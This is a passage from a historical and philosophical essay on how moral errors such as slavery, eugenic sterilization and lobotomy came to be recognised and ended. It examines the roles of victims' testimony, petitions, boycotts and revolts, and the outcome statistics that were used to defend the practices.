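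### The attacks

Defenders of slavery attacked the authors, which suggests that they took the books seriously. In April 1792, the month the House of Commons first voted for a gradual end to the slave trade, two London newspapers claimed that Equiano had been born in the Danish West Indies, which would have meant that he had invented his African childhood and his voyage on a slave ship. In his next edition, Equiano called this a falsehood meant to stop people buying the book, and appealed to those who had known him when he first reached England and spoke only an African language.

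Historians still disagree about whether Equiano was born in Africa, as his autobiography says. A baptismal record of 1759 and a naval muster roll of 1773 both give his birthplace as South Carolina, and *Where Was Equiano Born* (2024) describes doubts about the book's authenticity as pervasive in the scholarly literature. Officials might have written down the wrong birthplace, or Equiano might have given them the wrong one. If he was born in America, he probably based the chapters on Africa and the crossing on what other people had told him. Those chapters would then be weaker as testimony, though not necessarily false about the slave trade. Other records support much of his account of his later life as a slave and sailor.

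The attack on Prince was much nastier. James MacQueen, a former Glasgow newspaper editor who had worked for the planters' lobby, called her a "despicable tool" of the abolitionists in *Blackwood's Magazine* in November 1831, dismissing her testimony by treating her as someone else's instrument. Cournil shows that he copied Pringle's method of collecting witnesses. He quoted two women of African descent who had worked alongside Prince and described her as quarrelsome, dishonest and promiscuous. He also hinted that she was Pringle's mistress. Ordinary readers in Edinburgh could not check these claims or tell which witnesses to believe, and that stalemate helped the side that wanted nothing to change.

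Two libel suits followed, neither of them over the harm to Prince's own reputation. She gave evidence in both, according to Aljoe's *The Trials of Mary Prince* (2025). An American slave state would not have let her testify against a white man. In February 1833 Pringle won £5 from the magazine's London publisher, as The Spectator reported that week. The costs came to more than £600, which MacQueen had promised to cover. Wood then sued Pringle over the book. Notes from the UK's *Mary Prince the ambiguity of slavery in England* (2025) reports that the court thought the story exaggerated and awarded Wood £25.

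In Douglass's case the attack backfired. A white man named A. C. C. Thompson, who had lived near him in Maryland, wrote to a Delaware newspaper that he remembered Douglass, then called Frederick Bailey, as an unlearned and rather ordinary slave who could not have written such a book. Douglass thanked him in print, because many people had doubted that Douglass had ever been a slave, and Thompson, a defender of the slaveholders, had confirmed that he had.

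### What readers had lacked

Most British readers had never seen a plantation, and planters' friends told them that slaves were content. Prince heard this claim in London and it made her angry. "All slaves want to be free," she replied. She compared slavery with the work of English servants, a comparison that readers could follow without a theory of natural rights. Servants worked hard too, she said, but one with a bad master could give notice and find another.

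Douglass could make people notice what a familiar word meant. *Frederick Douglass and the Challenge of Seeing Clearly* (Case, 2022) describes a Boston meeting in 1842 at which Douglass introduced himself as a thief. "I stole this head, these limbs, this body," he told the audience, and said he had run off with them. The year his *Narrative* appeared, two Presbyterian ministers in Cincinnati debated whether slaveholding was sinful, for eight hours a day on four days. One kept citing Bible passages that accept slavery, and the other kept appealing to general principles of fairness. Douglass instead described standing in a line as a child while appraisers priced him like the cattle.

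Douglass's speaking also counted as evidence, because many white Americans, including some abolitionists, believed that Black people were incapable of speaking as he did. He also knew things that free people had overlooked. Coffee notes that republican political thought had defined freedom as the opposite of slavery since Roman times, yet its canon included no author who had been a slave. Douglass knew from experience that contempt could outlast a change in the law, and he warned that emancipation alone would leave Black Americans "slaves of the community at large".

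It is hard to say how many people these books converted, since nobody was measuring that at the time. Most of Equiano's subscribers were already allies, and the cheap edition of Prince's book went to antislavery associations. By the 1830s, in Cournil's account, the planters' spokesmen had largely stopped trying to win the moral argument and talked about economic ruin instead, so Prince was adding to a case that was already going well. Douglass's *Narrative* sold around 30,000 copies by 1860, in a country of 31 million people. Testimony clearly gave campaigners material and sustained their conviction, and it presumably won over some doubters as well.

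### Experiments on personal stories

Political scientists have since measured a similar effect. In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, Kalla and Broockman (2020) ran three field experiments in seven parts of the United States, in which 230 canvassers talked with 6,869 voters. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In the first experiment, on unauthorized immigrants, some canvassers offered only arguments, while others also exchanged personal stories with voters and listened without judging them. The arguments alone had no detectable effect on prejudice or policy views. The conversations with stories reduced hostility by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. Two further experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and 0.04 standard deviations.

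These effects are small. If opinions roughly follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.08 standard deviations would raise support for a policy from 40% to about 43%. That could decide a close vote but would barely be noticeable where nearly everyone accepts a practice. An earlier trial by the same researchers, with 501 voters in Miami, had found a larger effect that lasted three months, so the estimate shrank as the samples grew. In 2015 the journal *Science* retracted the study that had made this kind of canvassing famous, after Broockman, Kalla and a colleague found signs that its data were not genuine.

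The conversations combined several elements, including voters telling their own stories and hearing other people's. Kalla and Broockman (2023) tested these elements separately in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*. Their results favoured perspective-getting, their term for hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group. This is the element closest to testimony, so the finding gives some support to Prince's belief that people in England needed to hear from a slave.

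The comparison has limits. Voters canvassed in 2018 had no money at stake, and nobody like MacQueen was there to call the canvasser's story a lie. The experiments also started with someone already willing to listen, whereas the sterilization survivors took decades to find a listener.

### Sterilization survivors, heard late

Most people whom American states sterilized could speak, but their files contain what officials wrote about them. In August 1964 North Carolina's Eugenics Board considered a 20-year-old Black woman whom researchers writing in The Conversation call Bertha, because the state has blacked out her name. The board noted an IQ of 62 and "sexual promiscuity", and her guardian signed the form without her input. Anyone she complained to afterwards could look up her diagnosis and discount what she said. Many survivors felt ashamed and told nobody, not even close relatives.

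Other victims did not know what had happened to them. Surgeons in Alberta sterilized Leilani Muir in 1959, when she was fourteen and living in an institution for "mental defectives". They told her they were taking out her appendix. She learned the truth only after she had married and could not conceive. She had scored 64 on an IQ test as a child, but later scored 89, within the normal range. In January 1996 a judge awarded her about C$740,000 and condemned the way the province had treated her. Hundreds of other survivors sued. In 1998 the Alberta government introduced a bill to cap their payments by overriding their constitutional rights, but withdrew it almost at once because the public reaction was so hostile.

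The Relf sisters' case is the main exception to the long delay. In June 1973 a federally funded clinic in Montgomery, Alabama, arranged the sterilization of Minnie Lee Relf, aged fourteen, and Mary Alice, aged twelve. Their mother, who could not read, had signed a form with an X, thinking it was for contraceptive injections. The family found lawyers at the Southern Poverty Law Center within weeks, and the case was soon national news. Their suit led to the 1974 ruling that officials had pressed welfare recipients into sterilization, and to federal rules on consent. The sisters were poor, Black and young, so prejudice should have worked against them as it had against Bertha. But the operation was recent, the parents were able to object, and by 1973 Alabama had civil rights lawyers looking for such cases.

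Elsewhere, people began to listen to victims long after the operations had ended. The dates in the table are approximate, and the information on the German, Swedish and North Carolina payments comes from Weindling.

| Place | Programme ended | Survivors widely heard | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1945 | 1980s | 5,000 marks, from 1980 |
| Alberta | 1972 | 1996 | C$740,000 to Muir, settlements for others |
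| North Carolina | 1973 | 2002 | $20,000 at first |
| Sweden | 1975 | 1997 | 175,000 kronor, from 1999 |
| Japan | 1996 | 2018 | 3.2 million yen in 2019, 15 million from 2025 |

The gap is more than twenty years in every row. By then most of the officials responsible had retired or died, and a government that admitted the wrong lost little besides the money it paid. Survivors had also died, which reduced the total it had to pay.

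Testimony that was first rejected and later accepted had not always changed much. North Carolina sterilized Elaine Riddick in 1968, when she was fourteen and had just given birth after a rape. She sued, and in 1983 a jury decided against her. In 2002 the *Winston-Salem Journal* published a long investigation based on the Eugenics Board's own records, and the governor at the time apologized. In 2011 Riddick told the same story in front of television cameras to a task force appointed by the governor, and two years later the legislature set aside $10 million for survivors. The main difference between 1983 and 2011 was what her listeners already knew and were ready to believe.

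Sweden followed a similar course. Historians had published research on the sterilizations before August 1997, when the journalist Maciej Zaremba wrote about them in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*. Maria Nordin, whom the state had sterilized in 1943 as feeble-minded, was among those who then spoke to reporters. She had done badly at school because she had no glasses and could not see the blackboard. The government had already refused her request for compensation on the ground that the operation was legal at the time. After the articles appeared, the government set up an inquiry, and parliament approved payments in 1999.

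After the war, survivors' organizations in Germany asked for operations to restore fertility, which had a good chance of working for many of the men. Weindling reports that medical officials ignored these requests. Women whom Carl Clauberg had sterilized by injection at Auschwitz did receive payments from 1951, because West Germany treated experiments separately from court-ordered sterilizations. But officials based the payments on lost earnings, so a woman with a prosperous husband could get nothing.

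Japanese survivors waited longest for a court to accept their claims. By the government's later count, doctors sterilized about 25,000 people under the 1948 law, some 16,500 of them without consent. A woman who uses the name Junko Iizuka, sterilized at sixteen, began campaigning in 1997, and for two decades officials told her that the operation had been lawful. In January 2018 another woman filed the first suit, and others followed. In 2019 parliament offered each survivor an apology and 3.2 million yen. Several courts agreed that the law had violated the constitution but dismissed the claims because more than twenty years had passed. On 3 July 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that letting the state rely on this time limit would be grossly unjust. Prime Minister Kishida apologized to survivors in person two weeks later, and in October parliament approved 15 million yen (about $100,000) for each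 survivor and smaller sums for spouses.

Except in the Relf case, then, testimony did little to end these programmes, though it did more to expose them as wrong. Germany's programme ended with the Nazi defeat in 1945, but West German officials continued to regard it as legitimate for another generation. Survivors' accounts and historians' work helped to change that view. Most of these victims got a hearing only when it was too late to protect others, which is a problem for anyone relying on victims to raise the alarm.

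### Lobotomy and the ability to complain

Lobotomy could leave patients unable to recognize or report the harm it had done. The frontal lobes help people to plan, start things and notice their own failings, and damage there can leave a patient passive and unaware that anything has changed. The effects varied widely, and some patients went home, held jobs and could describe what the operation had done to them. But to busy ward staff, a patient who had lost the drive to object looked like one who had got better. Patients also had a psychiatric diagnosis before the operation, which already made people much less likely to believe them. Relatives usually gave the consent and reported on the results. Some were grateful, and those who were not had to regret a decision they had made themselves.

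Money and influence did not help Rosemary Kennedy, the 23-year-old sister of the future president. Freeman and Watts lobotomized her in November 1941, and afterwards she could barely walk or speak. Her family kept her out of sight, and the public did not learn about the operation for decades.

Some of the most useful witnesses were patients who had narrowly escaped lobotomy. The New Zealand writer Janet Frame was on the list for the operation in the early 1950s, but the hospital superintendent cancelled it after reading in a newspaper that her first book had won a prize. The prize gave him a new reason to take her mind seriously, though she was the same patient as before. Her novel *Faces in the Water* (1961) describes life on wards where surgeons did operate.

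Howard Dully gave the best-known account by someone who had the operation. Freeman lobotomized him through the eye sockets in California in December 1960, when he was twelve, after his stepmother complained that he daydreamed, resisted going to bed and turned on lights in the daytime. Dully spent much of his youth in institutions and later became a bus driver. Because he had no memory of the procedure, he had to research what had happened. In his fifties he worked with radio producers, read Freeman's notes on his case in a university archive, and asked his father on tape why he had allowed the operation. National Public Radio broadcast the result, *My Lobotomy*, in November 2005, and a book followed in 2007.

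People who had thought of lobotomy, if at all, as something out of a horror film learned from Dully's account how casually it was performed. The account reached them nearly 45 years after his operation and 38 years after the last one Freeman performed. By then, hospitals had given up lobotomy without hearing from many patients like him.

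## Protest: organized movements and revolt

Mary Prince's story reached British readers because the Anti-Slavery Society's secretary edited it and local associations bought it in bulk. Readers could believe Prince and still do nothing, but movements also use petitions, boycotts and revolts, which make it harder to do nothing. These can even force change on people who still see no wrong in a practice, so it is often hard to tell whether a protest exposed a moral error or only ended the practice.

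### The petitions

The Quakers, a Protestant group outside the Church of England, had members in trading towns across the country who wrote to one another constantly. In 1783 they petitioned Parliament against the slave trade. Nine of the twelve men who founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade in London in May 1787 were Quakers. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, attributes the timing largely to the American Revolution and its aftermath. Quakers could not sit in Parliament because they refused to swear oaths, so the society relied on William Wilberforce, an evangelical Anglican, to speak for it there.

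The London abolition committee at first wrote to trusted contacts. *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery* (Jones, 1998) credits Manchester's abolitionists with turning this effort into a mass campaign. In December 1787 they started a petition "from the people at large", spent almost £130 advertising it in newspapers throughout Britain, and wrote to the mayor of every principal town asking for more petitions. Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament* reports that the Manchester petition had 10,639 signatures, equal to more than a fifth of the town's population. Manchester did a good deal of business that depended on slavery, and London journalists had expected the north of England to defend the trade.

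Raising a petition took some planning. In Plymouth, according to Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning*, a group of local men signed a request to the mayor for a public meeting, and the meeting then agreed on a text for the townspeople to sign. In 1825 one organizer, the chemist John Prideaux, advised a neighbouring town to hold a private meeting first and decide what each person would do at the public one. Lawyers supplied nearly a quarter of the names on Plymouth's largest request to the mayor.

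The figures below come mainly from Jones, except the totals for 1833 and the number of petitions in 1814, which are historians' usual estimates.

| Year | Petitions | Signatures | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | more than 100 | no reliable total | a law against the worst crowding on slave ships |
| 1792 | 519 | up to 390,000 | the Commons voted for gradual abolition, and the Lords stalled |
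| 1814 | about 800 | 750,000 | Britain pressed France to give up its slave trade |
| 1833 | more than 5,000 | about 1.3 million | Parliament abolished colonial slavery |

The historian Seymour Drescher extrapolated the 1792 signature total from newspaper reports of 44 petitions, and newspapers tended to report the big ones. His figure implies an average of about 750 names per petition. Glasgow raised more than 13,000, but the whole county of Shropshire raised only 464, and Jones thinks the estimate is probably a little high. Even half that total would have been remarkable in a country of about ten million people, few of whom could vote. The National Library of Scotland counts 185 of the 519 petitions as Scottish, and It Wisnae Us' *The Campaign to Abolish the Slave Trade* gives much of the credit to William Dickson, who toured Scotland for three months on the committee's behalf.

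People usually risked very little by signing a petition, which limits what we can learn from the totals. The 1814 petitions had far more names than those of 1792, but they asked the government to curb the French slave trade, which Huzzey points out even Caribbean slave-owners could support. Signatures are stronger evidence of conviction when the signers had something to lose. Several people who had taken part in the trade signed a petition from Bristol in 1788. Drescher notes in *The Breakthrough 1787–92* that in Liverpool, the main slaving port, journeymen carpenters talked in 1792 of pulling down abolitionists' houses if the trade ended.

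Members of Parliament could ignore the early petitions fairly safely, because most of the people who signed had no vote. In April 1792 the Commons decided to end the slave trade gradually, by 1796. The Lords insisted on hearing the evidence themselves and never finished hearing it. After the French executed their king in January 1793 and went to war with Britain, any mass campaign looked revolutionary, and support fell away. Parliament abolished the trade in 1807 without a petition campaign close to the scale of the one in 1792.

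By 1833 ignoring the abolitionists had become riskier for politicians, because the Reform Act of 1832 had enlarged the electorate and local societies were pressing candidates to pledge support for emancipation. In May the colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, proposed to free enslaved children under six and make everyone older work for their masters for another twelve years. Two Quaker women organized a petition in protest, and 187,157 women signed it in ten days. In July an amendment to cut the term to one year failed by only seven votes. Under this pressure, Stanley reduced the term to seven years.

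The owners had influence too. Stanley first offered them a loan of £15 million, which became a grant of £20 million, about two-fifths of what the government spent in a year. British taxpayers therefore paid most of the money, and the owners also received further years of forced labour from the freed people. Public pressure remained useful after the law passed. In July 1835 the governor of Jamaica, Lord Sligo, wrote to a sympathetic peer asking for an anti-slavery demonstration in Britain to help him restrain the planters.

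### The sugar boycott

Anyone who bought groceries could join a boycott, even if they had no part in petitioning Parliament. In 1791 the pamphleteer William Fox urged people to give up West Indian sugar and rum. He calculated that a family using five pounds of sugar a week could prevent the enslavement or murder of one person by abstaining for 21 months. Fox cannot have known this with any precision, but his calculation linked slavery to what each household bought. Clarkson estimated that 300,000 people gave up sugar.

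The sugar boycott mostly hurt the people who went without and their grocers. The planters probably lost little, because the revolt in Saint-Domingue cut the world's sugar supply just as the boycott began, and prices rose. Jones argues that the boycott mattered more as a way of recruiting supporters, including women, whom the petitioners of 1792 had mostly left out. Clarkson also used it to help raise petitions. But boycotting was popular with political radicals, and opponents used this to present the cause as a French plot. In the summer of 1793 the London committee recommended abstaining from sugar, but it dropped the idea within two months.

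### Saint-Domingue and Jamaica

In August 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose against their owners and burned hundreds of plantations. The colony held about half a million slaves and produced more sugar than any other. Two years later the French commissioners there proclaimed emancipation, largely because they needed Black soldiers to fight the Spanish and British, and in February 1794 the government in Paris extended it to the other French colonies. Britain lost more than 12,000 soldiers, mostly to yellow fever, in a failed attempt to take Saint-Domingue. Haiti declared independence in 1804 after defeating an army Napoleon sent to regain control. Many planters lost their property and some lost their lives, but by the usual estimates well over 100,000 Black people died.

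News of the revolt at first hurt the British abolitionists. Wilberforce postponed his motion, and the planters' lobby published an account of the violence. Clarkson answered with a pamphlet arguing that only abolition of the slave trade could stop such revolts from spreading to the British islands. Petitioners in Sheffield repeated this argument, which gave legislators a reason to end the trade whether or not they thought slavery was wrong.

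The Jamaican revolt of 1831–32 came at a better moment for the campaign. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, had planned a strike in which people would refuse to go back to work after Christmas unless their owners paid them. It turned into an uprising of up to 60,000 people, a fifth of the island's slaves. The rebels destroyed property worth more than £1 million and killed about fourteen white people. Soldiers and militiamen killed some 200 rebels, and the courts had more than 300 others executed, including Sharpe.

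White colonists blamed the missionaries and tore down their chapels. Several missionaries then travelled to Britain and described the persecution to audiences and parliamentary committees. Jones thinks that religious groups' growing concern for persecuted fellow Christians, black and white, did much to revive the campaign. Officials were also frightened. Lord Howick, a junior minister at the Colonial Office, told the incoming governor of Jamaica in 1832 that only emancipation would remove the danger. The revolt had made slavery harder to maintain, and the repression that followed helped to discredit the slaveholders even among people who would never have defended the rebels' arson.

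### Anderson's argument about power

In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) uses the history of abolition to argue that power over other people generally biases moral reasoning. Powerful people can enforce rules that suit them, and because their subordinates cannot refuse, they easily come to think that everyone finds the rules acceptable. American slaveholders wrote at length that their slaves were happier than factory workers in the North, and many seem to have believed it.

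In her account, abstract argument did little to correct this, because slaveholders could accept a principle and dispute what followed from it. The abolitionists' favourite principle was the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we want to be treated. Richard Furman, a prominent Baptist minister in South Carolina, answered it in 1822. He wrote that a debtor may wish his creditor would cancel the debt, but the creditor has no duty to do so. In the same way, he argued, a slave's wish for freedom did not oblige the master to grant it. The rule required only that the master treat the slave as he could reasonably expect to be treated in the slave's place. People who believed that all souls were equal before God could likewise hold that God had given them unequal stations in life.

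Opponents of slavery had biases of their own. In the Examining Ethics podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson discusses the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted equal rights for women at once but thought that freeing slaves should take decades, even though he agreed that slavery violated their rights. She suspects that he accepted the delay because the slaves were African.

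Anderson thinks that open resistance did more. First, it was evidence against the claim that slaves were better off, since slaves kept escaping to the North and no free workers went south asking to be slaves. Second, it interrupted business as usual, so slaveholders could not wait for the argument to end. During the Civil War, hundreds of thousands of people escaped to the Union armies, and nearly 180,000 Black men served as soldiers. After that, it was much harder for white Northerners to maintain that slaves were content or unfit for freedom. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson also counts the free-labour systems that followed emancipation as tests of moral principles.

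There is better evidence that revolts influenced bystanders than that they influenced slaveholders. In August 1831, four months before the Jamaican revolt, Nat Turner led an uprising in Virginia in which rebels killed more than fifty white people. The revolt evidently prompted the state's legislature to debate gradual emancipation that winter, but the delegates voted 73 to 58 against taking action and then passed harsher laws against Black preachers and religious meetings. After the comparable shock of the Jamaican revolt, Parliament abolished slavery within two years. Most members of Parliament owned no slaves and lived across the Atlantic from any revolt, whereas slaveholders dominated the Virginia legislature. Resistance seems to have worked best when someone other than the slaveholders had the power to decide.

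### Few cases, and people who cannot protest

One objection is that Anderson generalizes from a few cases, mainly abolition and the American civil rights movement, which are famous because they succeeded. Slaves in many earlier societies also revolted, but Brown points out in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that no lasting movement against slavery arose before the British one of the eighteenth century. If revolts were common and abolition was rare, revolt alone cannot have been enough to end slavery.

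Anderson's best reply is that she never offered a law of history. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson 2023) presents bias reduction as a way to judge the process by which norms change, without assuming in advance which norms are right. In the podcast interview she compares it to a double-blind drug trial, which makes a result more trustworthy without guaranteeing it is true. This claim is more modest than a law of history, and more plausible. Testing it would still require comparing many episodes, including failures like Virginia's, and nearly all of her own examples are successes.

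The philosopher Agnes Tam, in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*, disputes a central case, the British campaign against slavery. Equiano and other Black abolitionists took part, but hardly any of the people in Britain who signed petitions or gave up sugar had ever been slaves. Tam also argues that the British public had long known slavery was evil and did nothing, because people felt bound by what other Britons expected of them. On her reading, the campaigners succeeded by making abolition a matter of national honour. If she is right, the movement did less to expose an error than to make people act on what they already believed. But she probably overestimates how much most Britons knew about conditions on the ships and plantations, and people can vaguely sense that slavery is bad without recognizing it as a wrong their own country must stop.

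The other objection is that some groups cannot protest at all. If the powerful learned only when their victims resisted, animals, small children and future generations could never gain anything. Yet Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and limited the working hours of factory children in 1833.

Tam's criticism helps Anderson somewhat. If people who had never been slaves made up most of the British movement, then others can protest on a victim's behalf and win. Anderson could accept this but say that such protesters are less reliable, because they bring their own biases and the victims cannot correct them. The record fits that fairly well, since for decades most British abolitionists asked for gradual emancipation, which few slaves would have chosen. On this view, people who cannot protest would gain less, later, and on terms set by others.

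In *Making Space for Justice* (2022), the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams calls what social movements do "engaged moral inquiry". In her view, movements produce moral knowledge, including knowledge of what an injustice is like for those who suffer it, and their members divide the labour. Some people march, strike or go to prison, others write criticism or make art, and a few become leaders. Applied to abolition, her account implies that Sharpe in Jamaica and the women who collected signatures in England could contribute to the same inquiry although they never met.

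A movement can also be wrong. Moody-Adams distinguishes progressive movements from regressive ones, which she says often begin as a backlash and draw on panic and fear. The distinction is useful but not sharp, since fear of another revolt helped to free the slaves in the British colonies. A big protest is much better evidence that many people care than that they are right. History Workshop's *Petition, Petition, Petition* calls petitions "a politically neutral technology" and notes that defenders of the established Church in Wales collected 2.3 million signatures before the First World War, more than the abolitionists did in 1833.

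### What researchers have measured

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. He compared votes in counties near protests with votes in other counties, and tracked newspaper coverage, speeches in Congress and opinion polls. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, and they got the most sympathetic coverage when police or white mobs attacked the protesters. When protesters began the violence, newspapers and politicians focused on law and order.

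Places that have riots differ in other ways from places that do not, so Wasow used rainfall to estimate how riots affected votes. Riots followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968, but fewer broke out where it rained. By comparing wetter and drier places, Wasow estimated that the violence moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide that year's election. The range is wide, and the method works only if April rain had no effect on the November vote except through the riots. Riots do not always move voters towards the Republicans. Ryan Enos and colleagues (2019) found that voters in Los Angeles became more willing to spend money on public schools after the 1992 riot.

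Wasow's results support part of Anderson's argument, because disruption did get the attention of people in power. They also suggest one reason the two Caribbean revolts affected British opinion so differently. In 1791 the planters could keep attention on what the rebels had done, while in 1832 the missionaries could describe what white colonists had done to chapels and congregations. But findings about votes in American counties may not apply to revolts in sugar colonies, and Wasow did not measure whether anyone came to see segregation as wrong.

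For *When Canvassers Became Activists* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and Colin Moore assembled more than 8,500 antislavery petitions sent to the United States Congress between 1833 and 1845. The House of Representatives had a rule against considering them for much of that time, so they failed to change the law. But when women and men canvassed the same places with the same request, women collected at least 50% more signatures. In a separate sample of people active in reform movements after the Civil War, women were four times as likely as men to have canvassed against slavery. Carpenter and Moore conclude that canvassing gave women skills and contacts that they used later, especially in the campaign for women's rights. A protest that fails in the legislature may still train the people who run the next one, though women who chose to canvass were probably more politically inclined to begin with.

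Recent work suggests that protest generally has modest effects. In *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (2024), Amory Gethin and Vincent Pons examined fourteen American movements from 2017 to 2022 using internet searches, Twitter posts and large surveys. The protests produced a lot of online activity, but only the Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020 detectably changed opinions or votes. In *When are social protests effective?*, a 2024 review, Eric Shuman and colleagues conclude that effectiveness depends on the audience. Nonviolent protest is good at mobilizing people who already sympathize, while more disruptive protest can lead resistant people to support a change of policy. The finding about disruptive protest resembles Anderson's view of slaveholders, although the people studied had much less at stake.

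### The campaign against psychosurgery

Lobotomy patients never had a movement like the abolitionists'. By the time other people organized a large protest on their behalf, in the early 1970s, lobotomy had nearly disappeared. Surgeons had turned to smaller operations that destroyed precise targets deep in the brain, a field they called psychosurgery. In 1967, after riots in Detroit, three Boston doctors wrote to the *Journal of the American Medical Association* asking whether brain disease might help explain why some slum residents rioted when most did not. Critics saw this as a plan to treat Black protest as an illness.

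Peter Breggin, a psychiatrist in Washington, led the campaign against psychosurgery. In February 1972 a congressman placed Breggin's article on the return of lobotomy in the *Congressional Record*. Breggin warned that surgeons were operating on women and children and might soon operate on prisoners and political troublemakers to control them. Civil rights activists and students joined the campaign, and their opposition helped to stop a planned centre for research on violence in Los Angeles.

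The most important case began in Michigan. Doctors at a state clinic planned to operate on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and aggression, in men they considered uncontrollably violent. The first man they chose was Louis Smith, who had killed a student nurse and had spent about seventeen years in a state hospital without a trial. Smith signed a consent form, his parents agreed, and two review committees approved. In January 1973 a legal aid lawyer, Gabe Kaimowitz, heard of the plan, told a newspaper and went to court. The state soon withdrew the project's funding, but the judges still heard the case.

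In July 1973 the judges ruled in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* that a patient confined against his will could not give valid consent to experimental brain surgery. Valid consent has to be competent, informed and voluntary. Nobody knew enough about the operation to inform Smith, the patient in the case, properly, and a man whose release depends on pleasing his doctors cannot easily refuse them. Smith's own conduct supported this reasoning. Once he learned that the law used to hold him was unconstitutional and that he would go free, he no longer wanted the operation. The ruling came from a county court and was not binding elsewhere, but it made such surgery on confined patients very hard to defend.

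Congress responded to the wider controversy in 1974 by telling a new National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects to investigate psychosurgery. The commission had two research teams examine 61 patients who had undergone various operations. More than half had improved significantly, a few were worse, and neither team found serious neurological or psychological damage that it could attribute to the surgery. The commission estimated that American surgeons performed about 400 psychosurgical operations a year. It found no evidence that surgeons were using the operations for social control or singling out minorities.

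Its 1977 report therefore recommended regulation instead of a ban. Surgeons could operate if an independent board approved and the patient consented. Prisoners and involuntary patients could also have the surgery, under extra safeguards that included a court's approval. The chairman, Kenneth Ryan, told the journal *Science* that he had not expected to come out in favour. The data were not conclusive, since the researchers depended on surgeons to supply the patients and had few untreated people for comparison. The data also concerned the newer operations, so they did not vindicate Freeman.

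The protesters were right that a locked ward was the wrong place to ask patients for consent. But on the evidence available in 1977, they were wrong about who was getting the surgery and probably too pessimistic about its effects on patients. Their campaign still shaped what followed. The government never made the commission's recommendations binding, and American surgeons performed fewer and fewer of the operations.

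## Outcome data: what the figures could and could not show

The commission that examined psychosurgery in the 1970s asked for data and, to its chairman's surprise, based its conclusions on them. The doctors who had performed lobotomies a generation earlier also had figures, almost all of them favourable.

Defenders of an entrenched moral error usually claim that it brings some benefit. Surgeons said lobotomy cured people, eugenicists said sterilization would make feeble-mindedness rare, and merchants said the slave trade trained sailors for the navy. Anyone with the right records can check such a claim without first winning an argument about rights or getting people to listen to a victim. But a practice can still look respectable when it fails to deliver the promised benefit, and delivering it doesn't make the practice right.

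### Moniz's first twenty patients

Between mid-November 1935 and the end of January 1936, Moniz's team operated on twenty patients in Lisbon. He published the results within months, counting seven patients as cured, seven as improved and six as unchanged. Ashley Robin, a psychiatrist at Runwell Hospital in Essex, later went back to the original reports for his thesis, *A Controlled Study of Leucotomy*, and pointed out that Moniz had followed the first patients for up to three months and the last for only one.

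Moniz had no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many of the fourteen patients who improved would have got better anyway. Many mental patients did. Robin cites a 1937 series in which half of 626 psychotic patients recovered or improved without any special treatment, and a review of nearly 4,000 cases of schizophrenia in which 26% had gone home. Moniz's sample of twenty was also very small. Even if it had been random, the true rate of improvement could have been anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

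Moniz also judged the results himself. He was a neurologist, and the patients came from other doctors' wards, so he had little idea what they had been like before. When some seemed apathetic after the operation, he suggested they might have been apathetic all along, since they "were not very well known before". José Sobral Cid, the psychiatrist who had sent him patients, did know them and complained that they came back diminished, but Cid had far less influence than Moniz. Baur (2013) attributes much of the operation's acceptance to the international reputation Moniz already had for his method of X-raying the brain's arteries, in *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon. In 1937 Moniz called leucotomy "a simple operation, always safe". Mustroph, Cosgrove and Williams (2022), in *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery*, note that he cited no adverse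 events.

Later reports mostly repeated the pattern. According to *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025), Freeman and Watts had operated on 200 people by 1942 and said that 63% had improved, 23% had not, and 14% had suffered complications or died. Swayze (1995) reviewed work published up to 1954 and found many uncontrolled studies claiming considerable benefit for at least a third of patients. Baur describes how physicians who gave the new treatments also evaluated them, usually published before long-term effects could appear, and often ignored deaths or blamed them on earlier illness.

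Almost any treatment does well under these conditions. Robin quotes a count from one psychiatric journal, where 75 of 76 uncontrolled trials reported success, compared with only eight of 23 controlled trials.

### The survey of ten thousand operations

The British government's national survey, *Leucotomy in England and Wales, 1942-1954* (Tooth and Newton, 1961), covered 10,365 operations. According to Mustroph and colleagues' summary, about 70% of the patients had improved, the same proportion Moniz had reported for his first twenty.

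With more than 10,000 cases, the margin of error from chance shrinks from twenty percentage points to about one. But the survey still had no comparison group, so although it measured precisely how many patients their doctors considered improved, it could not show how many would have improved without surgery.

The survey's figures for complications are also hard to interpret. The survey put mortality at 6%, new epilepsy at 1% and marked disinhibition at 1.5%. An earlier official estimate of mortality, which counted only deaths due to the operation, was about 2%. One American group cited by Robin found epilepsy in 8% of patients after six months, 10% after a year and 12% after two years, and in another series the first fit came on average more than three years after surgery. The national figure of 1% is therefore probably much too low, since finding late cases requires long follow-up, which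 few people did in the 1940s.

### Adding a comparison group

Doctors knew that lobotomy needed controlled studies. Freeman and Watts discussed the need in their own 1942 textbook, and an editorial in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* called for such studies in 1949. By the late 1950s Robin could find only nine studies with any kind of control group, and several of them were very weak.

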